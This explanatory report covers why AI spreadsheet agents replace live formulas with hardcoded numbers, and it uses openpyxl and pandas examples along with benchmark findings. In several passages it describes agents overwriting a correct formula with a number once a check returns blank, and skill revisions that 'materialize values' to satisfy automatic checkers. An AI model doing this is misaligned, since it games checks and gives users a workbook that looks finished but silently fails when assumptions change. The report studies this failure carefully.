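# Live formulas replaced by hardcoded values in spreadsheets edited by AI agents

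## What is lost when a number replaces a formula?

Some cells in a spreadsheet hold values that a person typed, such as a price or a tax rate. Others hold formulas, which compute a value from other cells. The grid displays only the result of each formula, so a casual reader cannot tell it from a typed number. When someone changes the price, the spreadsheet program recomputes every formula that depends on it but leaves the other typed values as they were.

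AI agents that build and edit spreadsheets sometimes leave a fixed number, called a hardcoded value, in a cell that should hold a formula. The number is usually right when the agent finishes. Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) tested agents on financial workbooks in *MBABench* and found that the hardcoded values were typically correct. This suggested to them that the agents had done the calculation elsewhere and failed to write it into the sheet as a formula.

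An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools or running code. It can access a workbook (the spreadsheet file with all its sheets) by running code, often in Python, that reads and writes the file directly, or by issuing commands inside a running spreadsheet program such as Excel or Google Sheets.

### A small workbook

Take a profit calculation on a single sheet, with labels in column A and everything else in column B.

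| Cell | Label | What the cell holds | What the screen displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Price | 20 | 20 |
| B3 | Units | 1000 | 1,000 |
| B4 | Cost ratio | 0.6 | 60% |
| B5 | Tax rate | 0.25 | 25% |
| B7 | Revenue | =B2*B3 | 20,000 |
| B8 | Cost | =B7*B4 | 12,000 |
| B9 | Profit | =B7-B8 | 8,000 |
| B10 | Tax | =B9*B5 | 2,000 |
| B11 | Net profit | =B9-B10 | 6,000 |

The four cells at the top are inputs, and the five below the gap are formulas. The layout follows two of the *20 principles for good spreadsheet practice* (2024) from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). Each input is entered once, in a section separate from the formulas, and the formulas refer to that cell instead of repeating its value. The tax rate, for example, is entered only in B5.

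### What the file holds

An .xlsx file is a compressed bundle of XML files, which are text files that wrap each piece of data in named tags. Every filled cell is a `c` element with its address in the `r` attribute. docx4java's *Scalar Formulas*, a page from the file format's reference text, explains that a formula cell contains an `f` element with the formula's text and a `v` element with the last computed result. Here is the profit cell with its formula, followed by the same cell with a plain number.

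```xml
<!-- B9 as a formula cell -->
<c r="B9">
  <f>B7-B8</f>
  <v>8000</v>
</c>

<!-- B9 as a plain number cell -->
<c r="B9">
  <v>8000</v>
</c>
```

The shorter version lacks the line that held the formula, and nothing else in it records that B9 ever had one. B9 now has the same form as an input, such as the price in B2, because the format uses `v` both for a typed number and for a formula's last result, as docx4java's *v (Cell Value)* explains.

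The `v` beside an `f` is the cached value. According to Microsoft's *Working with Formulas*, it saves time by letting a program put off calculation when it opens a file, but a file may omit it, and the program that opens the workbook then has to compute the result from the formula.

The formula is more important to keep than its result. Any spreadsheet program can calculate 8000 from `B7-B8`, but nobody can tell from 8000 alone whether it came from that formula, from revenue times one minus the cost ratio, or from an email.

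Excel can recalculate a missing cached value from its formula, but a missing formula can be recovered only from an older copy of the file, if one survives. The Python library openpyxl can load either formulas or their cached values, but it discards the cached values when it saves formula cells, and it has no calculation engine to replace them. Schwickerath, in *Allow keeping value cache with formula cells*, asked its developers for a way to write cached values because people who open a downloaded workbook in Excel's protected mode still need to see figures. *SheetAlign* (2026), a paper on spreadsheet agents, reports using the usual remedy, recalculating the generated workbooks in Excel on Windows before the final evaluation.

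The two versions of B9 look the same on screen because the grid displays values rather than formulas. The comma in 8,000, the font and the borders can also stay the same when the formula is replaced, because they come from a separate style setting. To see the difference, a user has to select the cell and look at the formula bar, the strip above the grid that shows the cell's actual contents.

In the example in Microsoft's *Replace a formula with its result in Excel*, a formula in D2 computes an invoice amount from three other cells. After a user converts it to a value, the cell still displays 1932.32 in currency format, but the formula bar now shows 1932.322. The page warns that Excel removes the formula permanently and recommends selecting Undo immediately if the replacement was accidental. A person who receives a finished file from an agent that edited it through code can't undo the replacement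 this way.

### Precedents, dependents and recalculation

Microsoft's *Display the relationships between formulas and cells* defines a cell's precedents as the cells its formula refers to, and its dependents as the cells whose formulas refer to it. For example, the precedents of profit in B9 are revenue in B7 and cost in B8, and its dependents are tax in B10 and net profit in B11.

Microsoft's *Excel Recalculation* describes what the program does with these links:

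1. Excel builds a dependency tree, a map of which cells depend on which others.
2. From the tree it derives a calculation chain, a list of all the formula cells in the order in which to compute them.
3. When a user enters new data, Excel marks every direct and indirect dependent of the changed cell as "dirty", meaning out of date.
4. It then works through the dirty cells in the order of the chain and computes each one again.

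In the profit workbook, only revenue uses the price in B2 directly. But cost and profit use revenue, tax uses profit, and net profit uses profit and tax, so changing the price makes all five formulas dirty, meaning they need to be recalculated. Changing the tax rate in B5 affects only tax and net profit, in B10 and B11. By default, the spreadsheet recalculates dirty cells immediately and automatically. People with very large workbooks sometimes switch to manual mode, where dirty cells aren't recalculated until someone requests it.

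A plain number has no precedents, so if B9 holds 8000 instead of a formula, it drops out of the calculation chain, and no change to price, units or cost ratio can mark it dirty. B10 and B11 are still formulas that read B9. A new price would therefore update revenue and cost but not profit, and B10 and B11 would keep using 8000.

People who change assumptions in a workbook depend on those links far more than on any single figure. Yen and colleagues describe a fund deciding whether to buy a company. An analyst builds a model that calculates an expected rate of return. The analyst's managers, who know spreadsheets well, then try out their own assumptions in the file, such as whether a product grows at 2% or 5%, and for how many years. They work on tight timelines and won't re-derive the model each time. They assume that changing a cell labelled as an assumption will update every figure that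 should depend on it.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark in which agents build financial workbooks from scratch, has a grading rule that covers one instance of this. If a financial model has a time component, every period must depend on a single labelled date, so that an analyst can move the whole timeline by editing one cell when a planned transaction is delayed.

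A workbook of correct hardcoded values gives results for only one set of assumptions, much like a printout. The person who asked for a spreadsheet presumably wanted to be able to change the assumptions and see new results.

### Overwritten formulas, missing formulas and embedded constants

A fixed number can end up in the wrong place in three ways:

- An agent overwrites an existing formula with a number.
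- An agent writes a number into a cell where the task called for a formula.
- An agent writes a formula that works, but types a constant into it where a reference to an input cell belongs.

This report is mainly about overwriting, which destroys a formula that the workbook's owner already had. It also covers missing formulas and embedded constants, which destroy nothing but have much the same causes and also do their damage when an input changes.

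In *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2008) separates human spreadsheet errors into quantitative errors, which make a value in the sheet wrong, and qualitative errors, which don't. A correct number that replaces a formula is a qualitative error when it is entered. Panko also borrows the term "latent error" from the psychologist James Reason for a fault that does no harm when it is made but raises the chance of harm later.

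**Overwriting** is replacing a formula with a number, as when 8000 replaces `=B7-B8` in B9 of the profit workbook. Panko admits that he and Halverson left it out of their original 1996 classification, probably because they had looked at how people build and inspect spreadsheets, not how they use them afterwards. Przasnyski, Leon and Seal (2011), in *In Search of a Taxonomy for Classifying Qualitative Spreadsheet Errors*, class it among the errors that end users make once a spreadsheet is in operation, and suggest preventing it with training and controls such as cell protection. An agent asked to update an old workbook is in about the same position as that end user.

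Chauhan, who runs the Office product group at Microsoft, describes an internal evaluation in *Excel as a Literate Computation Surface for AI* (2026). The task was to update a public company's financial model with new quarterly results. Microsoft's Excel Agent entered the reported figures and left the totals, margins and growth rates as formulas. A chat-based model, given a comparable update, overwrote calculated fields with values it had inferred, and the sheet still looked plausible. This is fair evidence that overwriting happens, but a vendor's account of its own product outperforming an unnamed rival on a single workbook is too limited to establish which products do it or how often.

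Sometimes a formula is missing because the agent never wrote one. Suppose B11 is empty, a user asks for net profit, and the agent types 6000. Przasnyski and colleagues list this under "Lack of Explicit Formulas", which covers numbers whose calculation isn't in the spreadsheet, even if some of the inputs are. Yen and colleagues found a large example in a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows. The agent, Claude on the web, filled the output columns with numbers it had computed outside Excel. The numbers were right and would have passed a check against the values in a reference solution. A second language model, acting as grader, failed the work because the core logic was nowhere in the workbook.

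This kind of error takes more judgement to identify than most overwriting, because an existing formula is good evidence that the owner wanted one, while an empty cell is no evidence either way. *Skill Transfer* (2026) reproduces instructions for spreadsheet agents on when to write formulas and when to write numbers. Under these instructions, the agent must write formulas if the task is to build, fix, extend or preserve spreadsheet behaviour, or if the workbook should update when its source cells change. It may write numbers if the user explicitly asks for static final values.

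A hardcoded value can also be embedded in a formula. If B10 contains `=B9*0.25`, the tax is still 2,000 and still updates when profit changes, but changing the tax rate in B5 no longer affects it. Przasnyski and colleagues give the example of a cell that calculates the volume of a wall. It displays 240 cubic feet and contains `=6*2*20`. Someone who wants a taller wall has to work out which number is the height, and may well change the wrong one. In another example, a required profit margin of 30% is typed into two formulas, and a user has to remember to change both. They exempt constants that can't change, such as pi, or the number 1 where it stands for 100%.

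Panko calls hardcoding numbers in formulas the most common qualitative error, and cites a 1997 experiment by Teo and Tan in which students who had done this made more mistakes when they later changed the assumptions. *An Investigation of the Incidence and Effect of Spreadsheet Errors* (Blayney, 2008) suggests that people dismiss the error because the figure is right when they type it and the flaw may never affect the bottom line. Both points are true of any one constant, but Poeltl and colleagues still prohibit hardcoded numbers in the formulas of every workbook in their benchmark, so that all of a workbook's calculations use one coherent set of assumptions.

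An embedded constant is also harder to find than an overwritten formula, because the cell still begins with an equals sign and still changes when some of the inputs change. Comparing the number of formula cells before and after an edit would reveal the 8000 in B9 but not the 0.25 in B10.

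## How does opening a workbook for its values erase the formulas?

An agent can erase every formula in a workbook, without editing any of the cells that held them, by opening the file in a mode that loads results instead of formulas and then saving it. This can happen with openpyxl, which agents commonly use to read and write .xlsx files, and with pandas, a Python library for analysing tables of data that relies on openpyxl to read these files.

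### One value per cell

The openpyxl function `load_workbook` copies a workbook into memory, where each cell has a single attribute, `value`, for its contents. A formula cell in the file has both a formula and a cached value, and the `data_only` option determines which one the script gets. According to the openpyxl documentation, the options are the formula, which is the default, or the value stored the last time Excel read the sheet.

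For the profit cell in the example workbook, the two modes give these results:

| How the script loads the file | What `ws["B9"].value` returns |
|---|---|
| `load_workbook("profit.xlsx")` | `"=B7-B8"` |
| `load_workbook("profit.xlsx", data_only=True)` | `8000` |

No openpyxl setting returns both a cell's formula and its stored result. In the version 2.4 source code, the function that reads a cell looks up both the `v` element, which holds the result, and the `f` element, which holds the formula. If the cell has a formula and `data_only` is off, the function replaces the result with the formula's text, preceded by an equals sign. If `data_only` is on, it keeps the result and ignores the formula.

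The default mode in openpyxl is safe for formulas but inconvenient for an agent that needs a figure. The agent gets the text `"=B9-B10"` instead of the net profit, and openpyxl can't calculate the result. The easiest way to get the number is a value-only load, with `data_only=True`.

### A changed label that costs five formulas

Suppose a user asks an agent for the net profit in the example workbook, and also asks it to change the label "Cost ratio" to "Cost as share of revenue". A short script can do both:

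```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

wb = load_workbook("profit.xlsx", data_only=True)
ws = wb.active
print(ws["B11"].value)                  # 6000
ws["A4"] = "Cost as share of revenue"
wb.save("profit.xlsx")
```

The `load_workbook` line reads the file into memory, where B7 to B11 now hold plain numbers. The next line selects the sheet, and the `print` line gives the correct answer. The line after that changes a label in column A, which no formula refers to. The file on disk keeps its formulas until the last line writes the copy in memory over it.

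Here are the five formula cells in the file before and after the script runs, without their style settings:

```xml
<!-- before -->
<c r="B7"><f>B2*B3</f><v>20000</v></c>
<c r="B8"><f>B7*B4</f><v>12000</v></c>
<c r="B9"><f>B7-B8</f><v>8000</v></c>
<c r="B10"><f>B9*B5</f><v>2000</v></c>
<c r="B11"><f>B9-B10</f><v>6000</v></c>

<!-- after -->
<c r="B7" t="n"><v>20000</v></c>
<c r="B8" t="n"><v>12000</v></c>
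<c r="B9" t="n"><v>8000</v></c>
<c r="B10" t="n"><v>2000</v></c>
<c r="B11" t="n"><v>6000</v></c>
```

The added `t="n"` only marks the contents as a number. The formulas are gone because openpyxl rewrites every cell from memory instead of changing only the one label in the old file. The code that does this, in openpyxl's *_writer.py*, creates an `f` element only for cells whose type is "formula", and there are no such cells after a value-only load.

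Saving a workbook loaded with `data_only` removes the formulas from every sheet, because the option applies to the whole file. The script read one formula cell, B11, and wrote to none, yet all five formulas disappeared. It would also have removed the formulas from any other sheets in the file, even ones it never referred to. The blog post *openpyxl* (tuxpool, 2025) warns programmers about the same outcome.

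The script's output shows no sign of a problem. The net profit it printed is correct, the new label is in place and the save raises no error. The reference entry for `data_only` describes what the cells will contain but doesn't mention saving. An agent that reopens the file to check its work will still find 6000 in B11.

The file can also be wrong as soon as the agent saves it. Suppose the agent had used the same value-only copy to raise the price in B2 from 20 to 25. With no formulas left to recalculate, the workbook would show the new price but keep the old revenue of 20,000 and net profit of 6,000. The correct figures are 25,000 and 7,500.

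People made this mistake long before AI agents did. In *How to save in openpyxl without losing formulae?*, ingles...@gmail.com (2015) described opening a workbook with `data_only=True` because the script needed the actual data. This worked until the user saved a workbook that contained formulas. The sums and joined text were still there, but clicking on a cell no longer showed a formula. To check, the user reloaded the saved file in the default mode, which returns any formulas a file contains, and got only the plain results. Charlie Clark, who maintains openpyxl, confirmed that you can't use `data_only=True` and keep the formulas, and said the documentation covers this.

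### Formulas saved without their results

An agent that makes its edit in the default mode keeps the formulas but loses their cached values, because openpyxl discards them when it saves. Every formula in the new file has an empty `v`, including those the edit didn't affect. Until a spreadsheet program recalculates and saves the file, a value-only load returns `None`, Python's empty value, for each formula cell.

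Verma (2017) posted a small test of this in *openpyxl returns None for value actually present and updated in the created sheet*. Cell C2 contained the number 5 and D2 contained `=C2`. A value-only load returned 5 for both cells. A script then changed C2 to 100 and saved the workbook with openpyxl. A second value-only load returned 100 for C2 and `None` for D2. In LibreOffice, a free spreadsheet program, the formula worked and showed 100.

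The missing values can be confusing because Excel displays the correct numbers. In *Opened file as data_only and calculated values are None*, Klein (2016) describes a script that pasted data into a template full of formulas, saved it and reopened it to read the results. Every calculated cell came back as `None`, although the same cells showed the right numbers when she opened the file in Excel. Excel had calculated them on opening, but the file on disk still didn't contain them. Another user, Thomas Nygårds, suggested having Excel open and save the file before the script read it again, which solved the problem.

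A missing result does no damage by itself. The damage comes when a script saves the workbook after the value-only load, as this one does:

```python
wb = load_workbook("profit.xlsx")
wb.active["B2"] = 25
wb.save("profit.xlsx")                  # formulas kept, results dropped

wb = load_workbook("profit.xlsx", data_only=True)
print(wb.active["B11"].value)           # None, not 7500
wb.active["A1"] = "Profit at new price"
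wb.save("profit.xlsx")                  # B7 to B11 are now blank
```

The first half of the script edits the workbook correctly, and a user who opened the file at that point would see a net profit of 7,500. The second half erases the formulas, although it looks like a sensible check followed by a small final edit. In the second copy, B7 to B11 contain neither formulas nor numbers, so openpyxl writes at most an empty `c` element for each of them. The script also uses the name `wb` for both copies, which makes it easy to save the wrong one.

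In *Formulas are becoming blank*, Isabaev reported this sequence to openpyxl's developers. He changed two cells on one sheet and saved the workbook, and pandas could then no longer read the results of formulas on a different sheet. To work around this, he loaded the new file with `data_only=True` and saved it again, which left the formula cells blank.

Blank cells are easier to notice than correct numbers, so a user will probably catch this loss sooner than the one in the label example. Catching it sooner doesn't help much if the script has already saved over the only copy.

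A 2020 reply in Verma's thread gives a few lines of Python that control Excel on Windows, so that the file can pass through Excel first. Excel isn't available on Linux, and later posters in that thread and in Klein's asked what to do there. An agent whose code runs on a Linux server has the same problem. In 2024 Akshara Ramasubbu tried using openpyxl instead of Excel, by opening a file, saving it and opening it again, but still got `None`. Her code loaded the file with `data_only=True`, so if it saved the workbook as she described, it would also have removed the formulas whose results she wanted.

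### Through pandas and back

An agent with a data question will often use pandas instead of working with openpyxl directly. The function `read_excel`, according to its documentation from pandas, reads an Excel file into a DataFrame, which is a table of values in memory. The method `to_excel` writes a DataFrame to an Excel file. Using one after the other on the same file looks like opening and saving a workbook, but it builds a new one:

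```python
import pandas as pd

df = pd.read_excel("profit.xlsx", header=None)
df.loc[3, 0] = "Cost as share of revenue"
df.to_excel("profit.xlsx", header=False, index=False)
```

pandas counts rows and columns from zero, so row 3, column 0 is cell A4. The `header` and `index` settings keep every cell in its original position. The result has the new label in A4 and plain numbers in B7 to B11.

pandas drops the formulas when it reads the workbook. In its source code, the reader calls openpyxl's `load_workbook` with `data_only=True` and `read_only=True` by default, so the DataFrame receives only cached values. This is reasonable for a library that analyses data, and reading alone doesn't change the file. A script can turn off `data_only` through `engine_kwargs`, but then the DataFrame contains the text of the formulas and none of their results.

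Writing the data back to the file loses more. In its default mode, the pandas writer that uses openpyxl creates an empty workbook instead of loading the existing one, then adds a sheet and fills in the values from the DataFrame. Any sheet that the script didn't write is therefore missing from the new file. The number formats are also lost, so the cost ratio appears as 0.6 instead of 60%. These changes at least give an attentive user reason to suspect that something happened to the file.

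pandas also has an append mode, which does load the existing workbook, by default with its formulas. What happens next depends on how the script handles a sheet that already exists:

- With "replace", pandas deletes the old sheet and creates a new one from the DataFrame, so the formulas on that sheet are gone but those on other sheets remain.
- With "overlay", it writes the DataFrame's values onto the old sheet cell by cell, and a formula survives only if the DataFrame doesn't cover its cell.

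Append mode also saves through openpyxl, so the formulas that survive have no cached values. If the script then calls `read_excel` on the file, it reads those formula cells as missing values, and writing that DataFrame back in the default mode would leave blanks where the formulas were.

### Other libraries

XlsxWriter, a Python library for creating workbooks, doesn't calculate formulas either. Its documentation, *Working with Formulas*, explains that the library stores 0 as the result of every formula and marks the file so that the spreadsheet program recalculates everything on opening. Programs that can't calculate, such as PDF converters and some mobile apps, display the zeros. Loading only the values in openpyxl would return the zeros too, and saving that copy would replace the formulas with hardcoded zeros. A net profit of 0 is easier to mistake for a real result than `None` is. A script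 can avoid the zeros by supplying each result when it writes the formula, which openpyxl doesn't allow.

SheetJS, a widely used JavaScript library, stores a cell's formula separately from its value. In the examples in SheetJS's *61 formulae*, cells are objects with the formula in a field called `f`. A script can therefore read a result without loading the workbook in a mode that leaves out the formulas.

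### Why openpyxl makes users choose

Older versions of openpyxl could write formulas, but when reading a file they ignored them and returned only the results, as Clark explained on the library's mailing list. He considered this inconsistent, and after a bug report the developers changed the library so that cells returned their formulas. This broke scripts that needed the numbers. Kaska (2013) started the discussion, *Read in Cell Value without Formula (as displayed text)*, because, after upgrading, he received text such as `=L13/100*ASIN(L2)` where his code expected a number.

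Clark thought that people who read a workbook to write it back would want to keep its contents, while people who used Excel only as a source of data would want just the calculated values. He proposed an option, `data_only=True`, for the second group. He wrote that it would use the cached value "(destructively)" to set the cell's value, and compared it to Excel's option to paste only values. A user, Iuri, who loaded large workbooks into a database, replied that this suited him because he never mixed formulas and cached values. The option appeared in version 1.8.0 on 8 January 2014, off by default, according to the release notes in openpyxl's *A Python library to read/write Excel 2007 xlsx/xlsm files* (2014).

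So the maintainer knew from the start that the option was destructive, and designed it for scripts that would never save the workbook. But many tasks require both reading values and saving the workbook. For example, an agent that has to report a figure and change a label needs the result of one cell and the formulas of all the others.

Users have long had such tasks and have repeatedly asked for a way to get both the formula and its result. Saglimbeni, in *load_workbook default mode*, offered to write a mode that loads them together. Letzler, in *please support access to the precomputed value and the formula simultaneously in cell*, was writing a program to improve number formats in spreadsheets and couldn't choose a format for a formula without knowing how large its result was. He asked for a second field, `precomputed_value`, next to `value`, and decided to do without formulas in his project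 in the meantime.

Others wanted openpyxl to save results along with formulas. Schwickerath requested this, and Kerr, in *Added support for writing formula-value tuples*, submitted a small change that let a script supply a formula and its result as a pair. The project declined the change. An early anonymous request, *formula calculation*, suggested that openpyxl should eventually compute the results itself, as the PHP library it was based on could. Len (2016), in *Function Evaluation*, shared some code for evaluating formulas but warned that it wasn't safe, because someone could hide a malicious command in a formula. Clark gave that risk as one of his reasons for not planning to add evaluation, and pointed to Pycel, a separate project that does calculate formulas.

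The fullest explanation of the design came after Laird (2025), in *access calculated value without resorting to data_only*, raised the matter again. Laird couldn't use `data_only=True` because saving would destroy the formulas, and found it inefficient to open a second copy just to see the results. Having looked at the code that reads a cell, he thought that it would be fairly simple to keep both. Clark answered that the developers had considered this and wouldn't add it, for several reasons:

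- A single `value` avoids any ambiguity about what a cell's value is. With two, scripts would have to check for formulas and still cope with results that no program had ever calculated.
- A cached value goes out of date when a script changes the workbook.
- Most cells will never have a cached value, but an extra attribute would take up memory for every cell, and memory use is possibly the library's biggest performance problem.

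Outdated values are the hardest problem to solve. If openpyxl kept both formulas and cached values, a script could change the price in B2 to 25 and then read a net profit of 6,000 from B11, even though the formula in that cell would now give 7,500. To prevent this, the library would have to track which cells depend on which others, as Excel does, or discard all the cached values at the first edit. The memory problem looks easier. In the 2013 discussion, Adam Morris suggested keeping the results in a separate list on each worksheet, which would need entries only for cells with formulas.

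Clark recommends opening two copies of the workbook, with one or both in read-only mode. openpyxl's *Optimised Modes* describes this mode as a way to read very large files with almost constant memory use, so the extra copy is less of a burden than Laird feared.

These are good reasons not to offer both values at once, but they don't explain why a script can save a value-only copy over the original without warning. Some people may want to do this, for example to send out a workbook without its formulas, and Clark's comparison with pasting values fits that use. But in Excel the user selects which cells to convert and can undo the change, whereas opening a workbook with `data_only=True` and saving it converts every formula in the file.

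## Why do agents calculate elsewhere and write in the result?

A value-only load erases formulas by accident. An agent can also deliberately calculate an answer in Python and write the number into a cell. This is write-back, and it can happen even when the agent loaded the workbook with its formulas intact.

### From the sheet to Python and back

Suppose the cost cell in the example workbook, B8, is empty, and a user asks an agent to fill it in. A script that uses write-back might look like this:

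```python
from openpyxl import load_workbook

values = load_workbook("profit.xlsx", data_only=True).active
wb = load_workbook("profit.xlsx")
ws = wb.active

cost = values["B7"].value * values["B4"].value    # 20000 * 0.6
ws["B8"] = cost                                   # writes 12000
wb.save("profit.xlsx")
```

The agent reads revenue and the cost ratio from a value-only copy and multiplies them in Python. It then writes the result into B8 in a second copy and saves only that copy, so revenue, profit, tax and net profit keep their formulas. But the multiplication exists only in the script, which the user may never see.

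A single line would have written the formula instead:

| | Writing the number | Writing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Code | `ws["B8"] = 12000` | `ws["B8"] = "=B7*B4"` |
| What Excel displays | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| What a value-only load returns before Excel recalculates | `12000` | `None` |
| What Excel displays if the cost ratio rises to 70% | 12,000 | 14,000 |

The formula takes three more characters to type than the result, but the agent doesn't have to read the inputs or multiply them. In a case this simple, saving effort can't be why agents write in the result instead.

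Developers clearly expect agents to hardcode calculated values anyway, since they write instructions against it. Mintlify, a documentation host, has a copy of a spreadsheet skill from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. In this one, the instructions under a heading marked "CRITICAL" require the agent to always use Excel formulas instead of calculating values in Python and hardcoding them. The instructions in *Skill Transfer* include an example labelled "Bad", in which a script computes an average in Python and writes 42.5 into cell D20. They also include a rule against choosing Python-computed values "merely because they are easier".

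Such rules don't explain why agents use write-back, and neither does a finished workbook, which contains the number but not the agent's reason for entering it. There are five plausible causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others. A cause is documented if a source shows it leading to write-back, inferred if the evidence fits but nobody has separated it from other causes, and conjectural if it is only plausible.

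### The agent can't test its formula

openpyxl can't calculate the formulas it stores, a limit that *CUA-Gym* (2026), which builds practice tasks for agents that operate computers, lists among its "bitter lessons".

An agent that writes `=B7*B4` into B8 therefore can't see the result, 12,000, without another program. If it mistakenly wrote `=B7*B5`, which multiplies revenue by the tax rate, openpyxl would accept that too. The agent can check a number immediately by printing it and comparing it with the inputs, so an agent instructed to verify its work has a good reason to prefer the number.

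The limitation is documented, but its effect on agents is mostly inferred. The most direct evidence is in *MindMemOS* (2026), a paper on a memory system for agents. It reproduces a spreadsheet skill that the system revised from experience. The skill permits formulas when the agent knows that Excel will recalculate them on opening, and recommends literal values when recalculation is unavailable.

A missing calculation engine can't be the whole explanation. Yen and colleagues tested several models in their own harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The harness used LibreOffice to recalculate the workbook after every write, so the agents could see what their formulas produced. GPT-5.4 still filled 24.7% of the cells in its answer sheets with plain numbers instead of references to the calculations. Agents working inside Excel, which has a calculation engine, also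 hardcoded values.

An agent can keep the formula even without a calculation engine. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that discover and improve skills, contains a skill for workbooks whose formulas have no cached values. The agent computes every result in Python, then edits the file's XML to put each result beside its formula. This takes the same calculation as write-back, but the agent puts the number in the `v` element and leaves the formula in the `f` element.

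Researchers could test this cause by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without automatic recalculation and counting the hardcoded cells. If the count fell sharply when the agent could see its formulas' results, the missing recalculation engine would be an important cause. GPT-5.4's answer sheets suggest that the count wouldn't fall to zero.

### The formula comes back blank or broken

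An agent may start with a formula and abandon it after a failed check. In the example workbook, the sequence would be:

```python
ws["B8"] = "=B7*B4"
wb.save("profit.xlsx")

check = load_workbook("profit.xlsx", data_only=True).active
print(check["B8"].value)      # None

ws["B8"] = 12000              # the "repair"
wb.save("profit.xlsx")
```

The formula is correct. `None` means only that no program has calculated it yet, but it looks like a failed write to an agent expecting 12,000. After the agent replaces the formula with the number, the same check returns 12000 and the task appears finished.

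*Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) documents a slower version of this. The researchers let agents revise their own skills over up to ten rounds. In each round, an agent attempted a batch of training tasks, then the same model read records of the attempts and proposed up to four edits to the skill. The researchers carried the edited skill forward if its score on separate validation tasks didn't fall.

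One of their tests was SpreadsheetBench, an older benchmark of spreadsheet edits based on forum posts. Given only failed attempts, the model focused on formula strings that left required cells empty, a defect the automatic checker could detect. The revised skill included instructions to write the output, reopen the file and check the cells. The procedure GPT-5.5 learned for these tasks also included a step to "materialize values", which means making actual results appear in the cells.

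Error messages can also lead an agent to calculate outside the spreadsheet. Yen and colleagues describe a Claude agent building a financial model with a circular reference, in which a formula depends on its own result. For example, interest depends on debt, debt depends on cash flow, and cash flow depends on interest. Excel can repeat such a calculation until the figures settle, but the agent's tools, openpyxl and LibreOffice, couldn't handle it. LibreOffice returned 1,044 `#VALUE!` errors from 1,782 formulas, and the agent began to rebuild the model in Python, using a repeated calculation. The session ended unexpectedly, so it isn't known whether the agent would have pasted the results into the sheet.

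In the Claude case, an agent switched from formulas to Python after errors, and Liu and colleagues document blank cells leading to a change in an agent's instructions. Neither shows an agent replacing its own correct formula with a number during one task, so that step is still inferred. Agents also don't always replace a broken formula with a number. In *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 submitted a banking model in which an existing formula now returned `#VALUE!`. It had either missed the error or left it alone.

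A log of the agent's actions could settle the question if it showed the agent writing a formula to a cell, reading `None` or an error from that cell, and then writing a number to it. Because these events have a fixed order, researchers with access to such logs could search for them automatically.

### Long calculations are easier to write as code

Some calculations are awkward to express in cells. Here is the core of a 15-year loan schedule in Python:

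```python
for month in range(180):
    interest = balance * annual_rate / 12
    balance = balance + interest - payment
```

The loop reuses the variable `balance` for all 180 months, overwriting the old figure each time. A spreadsheet needs a separate row for every month, with formulas that refer to the previous month's closing balance and a different formula in the first row. An agent can generate those formulas with a loop too, but it still has to design the layout and get every reference right, which the Python version doesn't require.

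This cause is inferred. The best example is the trading simulation mentioned earlier, which Claude on the web filled with hardcoded numbers. According to Yen and colleagues, a proper version would have needed helper columns that break the simulation into steps a reader can follow. They also found that agents inside Excel were especially likely to hardcode values on the harder tasks. In an extreme case, Claude in Excel hardcoded an entire financial model, including 2019 revenue, which should have been the number of orders multiplied by the price. That formula is no harder to write than the one for revenue in the example workbook, so if length was the problem, it must have been the length of the whole model.

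An agent's tools may also make formulas slower to write than numbers. In the harness that Yen and colleagues built, the `edit_cells` tool accepted a list of changes, while `set_cell_formula` wrote one formula per call. Claude Opus 4.6 needed 3,138 calls for one complex task. In workbooks with more than 1,400 formulas, recalculation sometimes exceeded a 90-second limit and corrupted formulas written late in the task. An agent in this harness could presumably have written a block of numbers with far fewer calls and much less waiting, although Yen and colleagues didn't test whether this affected its choice between formulas and numbers.

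But in the same harness, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote more formulas as the tasks became harder, and Claude wrote 6,001 in one task. Agents can also avoid a long calculation without hardcoding the result. On an easy mortgage task, the reference solution used 8,006 formulas to set out 180 monthly periods. The agents that Yen and colleagues examined on this task all used Excel's built-in payment function and wrote between 49 and 305 formulas each. Their workbooks couldn't handle a changing interest rate.

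Hard tasks differ from easy ones in many ways besides length, so a better test would vary only length. Researchers could ask for the same simulation over 10, 100 and 1,000 rows, then repeat the 1,000-row version with the helper columns already labelled. If agents hardcoded more as the number of rows grew and less when the columns were labelled, the difficulty of expressing the logic in cells would be a likely cause.

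### The request names only a result

People who work with spreadsheets usually assume that totals should update when the data changes, so a user may ask an agent to "fill in the totals" without stating it. The agent could treat the request as a question with a numerical answer and enter a correct number, such as 12000, instead of a formula.

Agents may write in calculated values because their instructions don't require formulas, but this is conjecture. Some real instructions do omit that requirement. In one *SPREADSHEETBENCH 2* task, the agent has to complete a financial model and "calculate Tax" for five years using a rate from another sheet. The benchmark's prompt for non-chart tasks lists pandas, openpyxl, NumPy and LibreOffice, and recommends writing a Python script to make the edit. It includes instructions to preserve formatting and leave filled cells alone, but none to use formulas.

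Yet agents given this prompt do write formulas. The benchmark describes two financial modelling tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 failed. In both, it entered formulas without a general instruction to do so. It failed because some of the formulas were wrong. In a banking model, for example, they followed textbook definitions but referred to the wrong rows. So an incomplete request doesn't by itself make an agent enter numbers instead of formulas.

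The wording of a request may matter more when the user seems to want an answer than when the user wants a spreadsheet model. A question such as "What is net profit?" calls for a figure, even if the figure goes into a workbook. In tests by Yen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote plain numbers particularly often when building lookup tables for multiple-choice questions. This pattern fits the conjecture, but it may have other causes.

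When a user doesn't specify formulas or static numbers, different skills can lead agents to opposite choices. The rules in *Skill Transfer* reserve static numbers for users who explicitly ask for them, so an agent following those rules should lean towards a formula. The skill in *MindMemOS* tells the agent to preserve formulas if the user explicitly requires reusable ones, so an agent following it may well enter a number.

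This would be the easiest of the five causes to test. Researchers could send an agent two versions of each request, one with an added sentence such as "The totals must update when the inputs change." If the agent wrote many more formulas in response to that version, this would confirm that agents can write them but don't assume that users want them.

### Tests reward matching values

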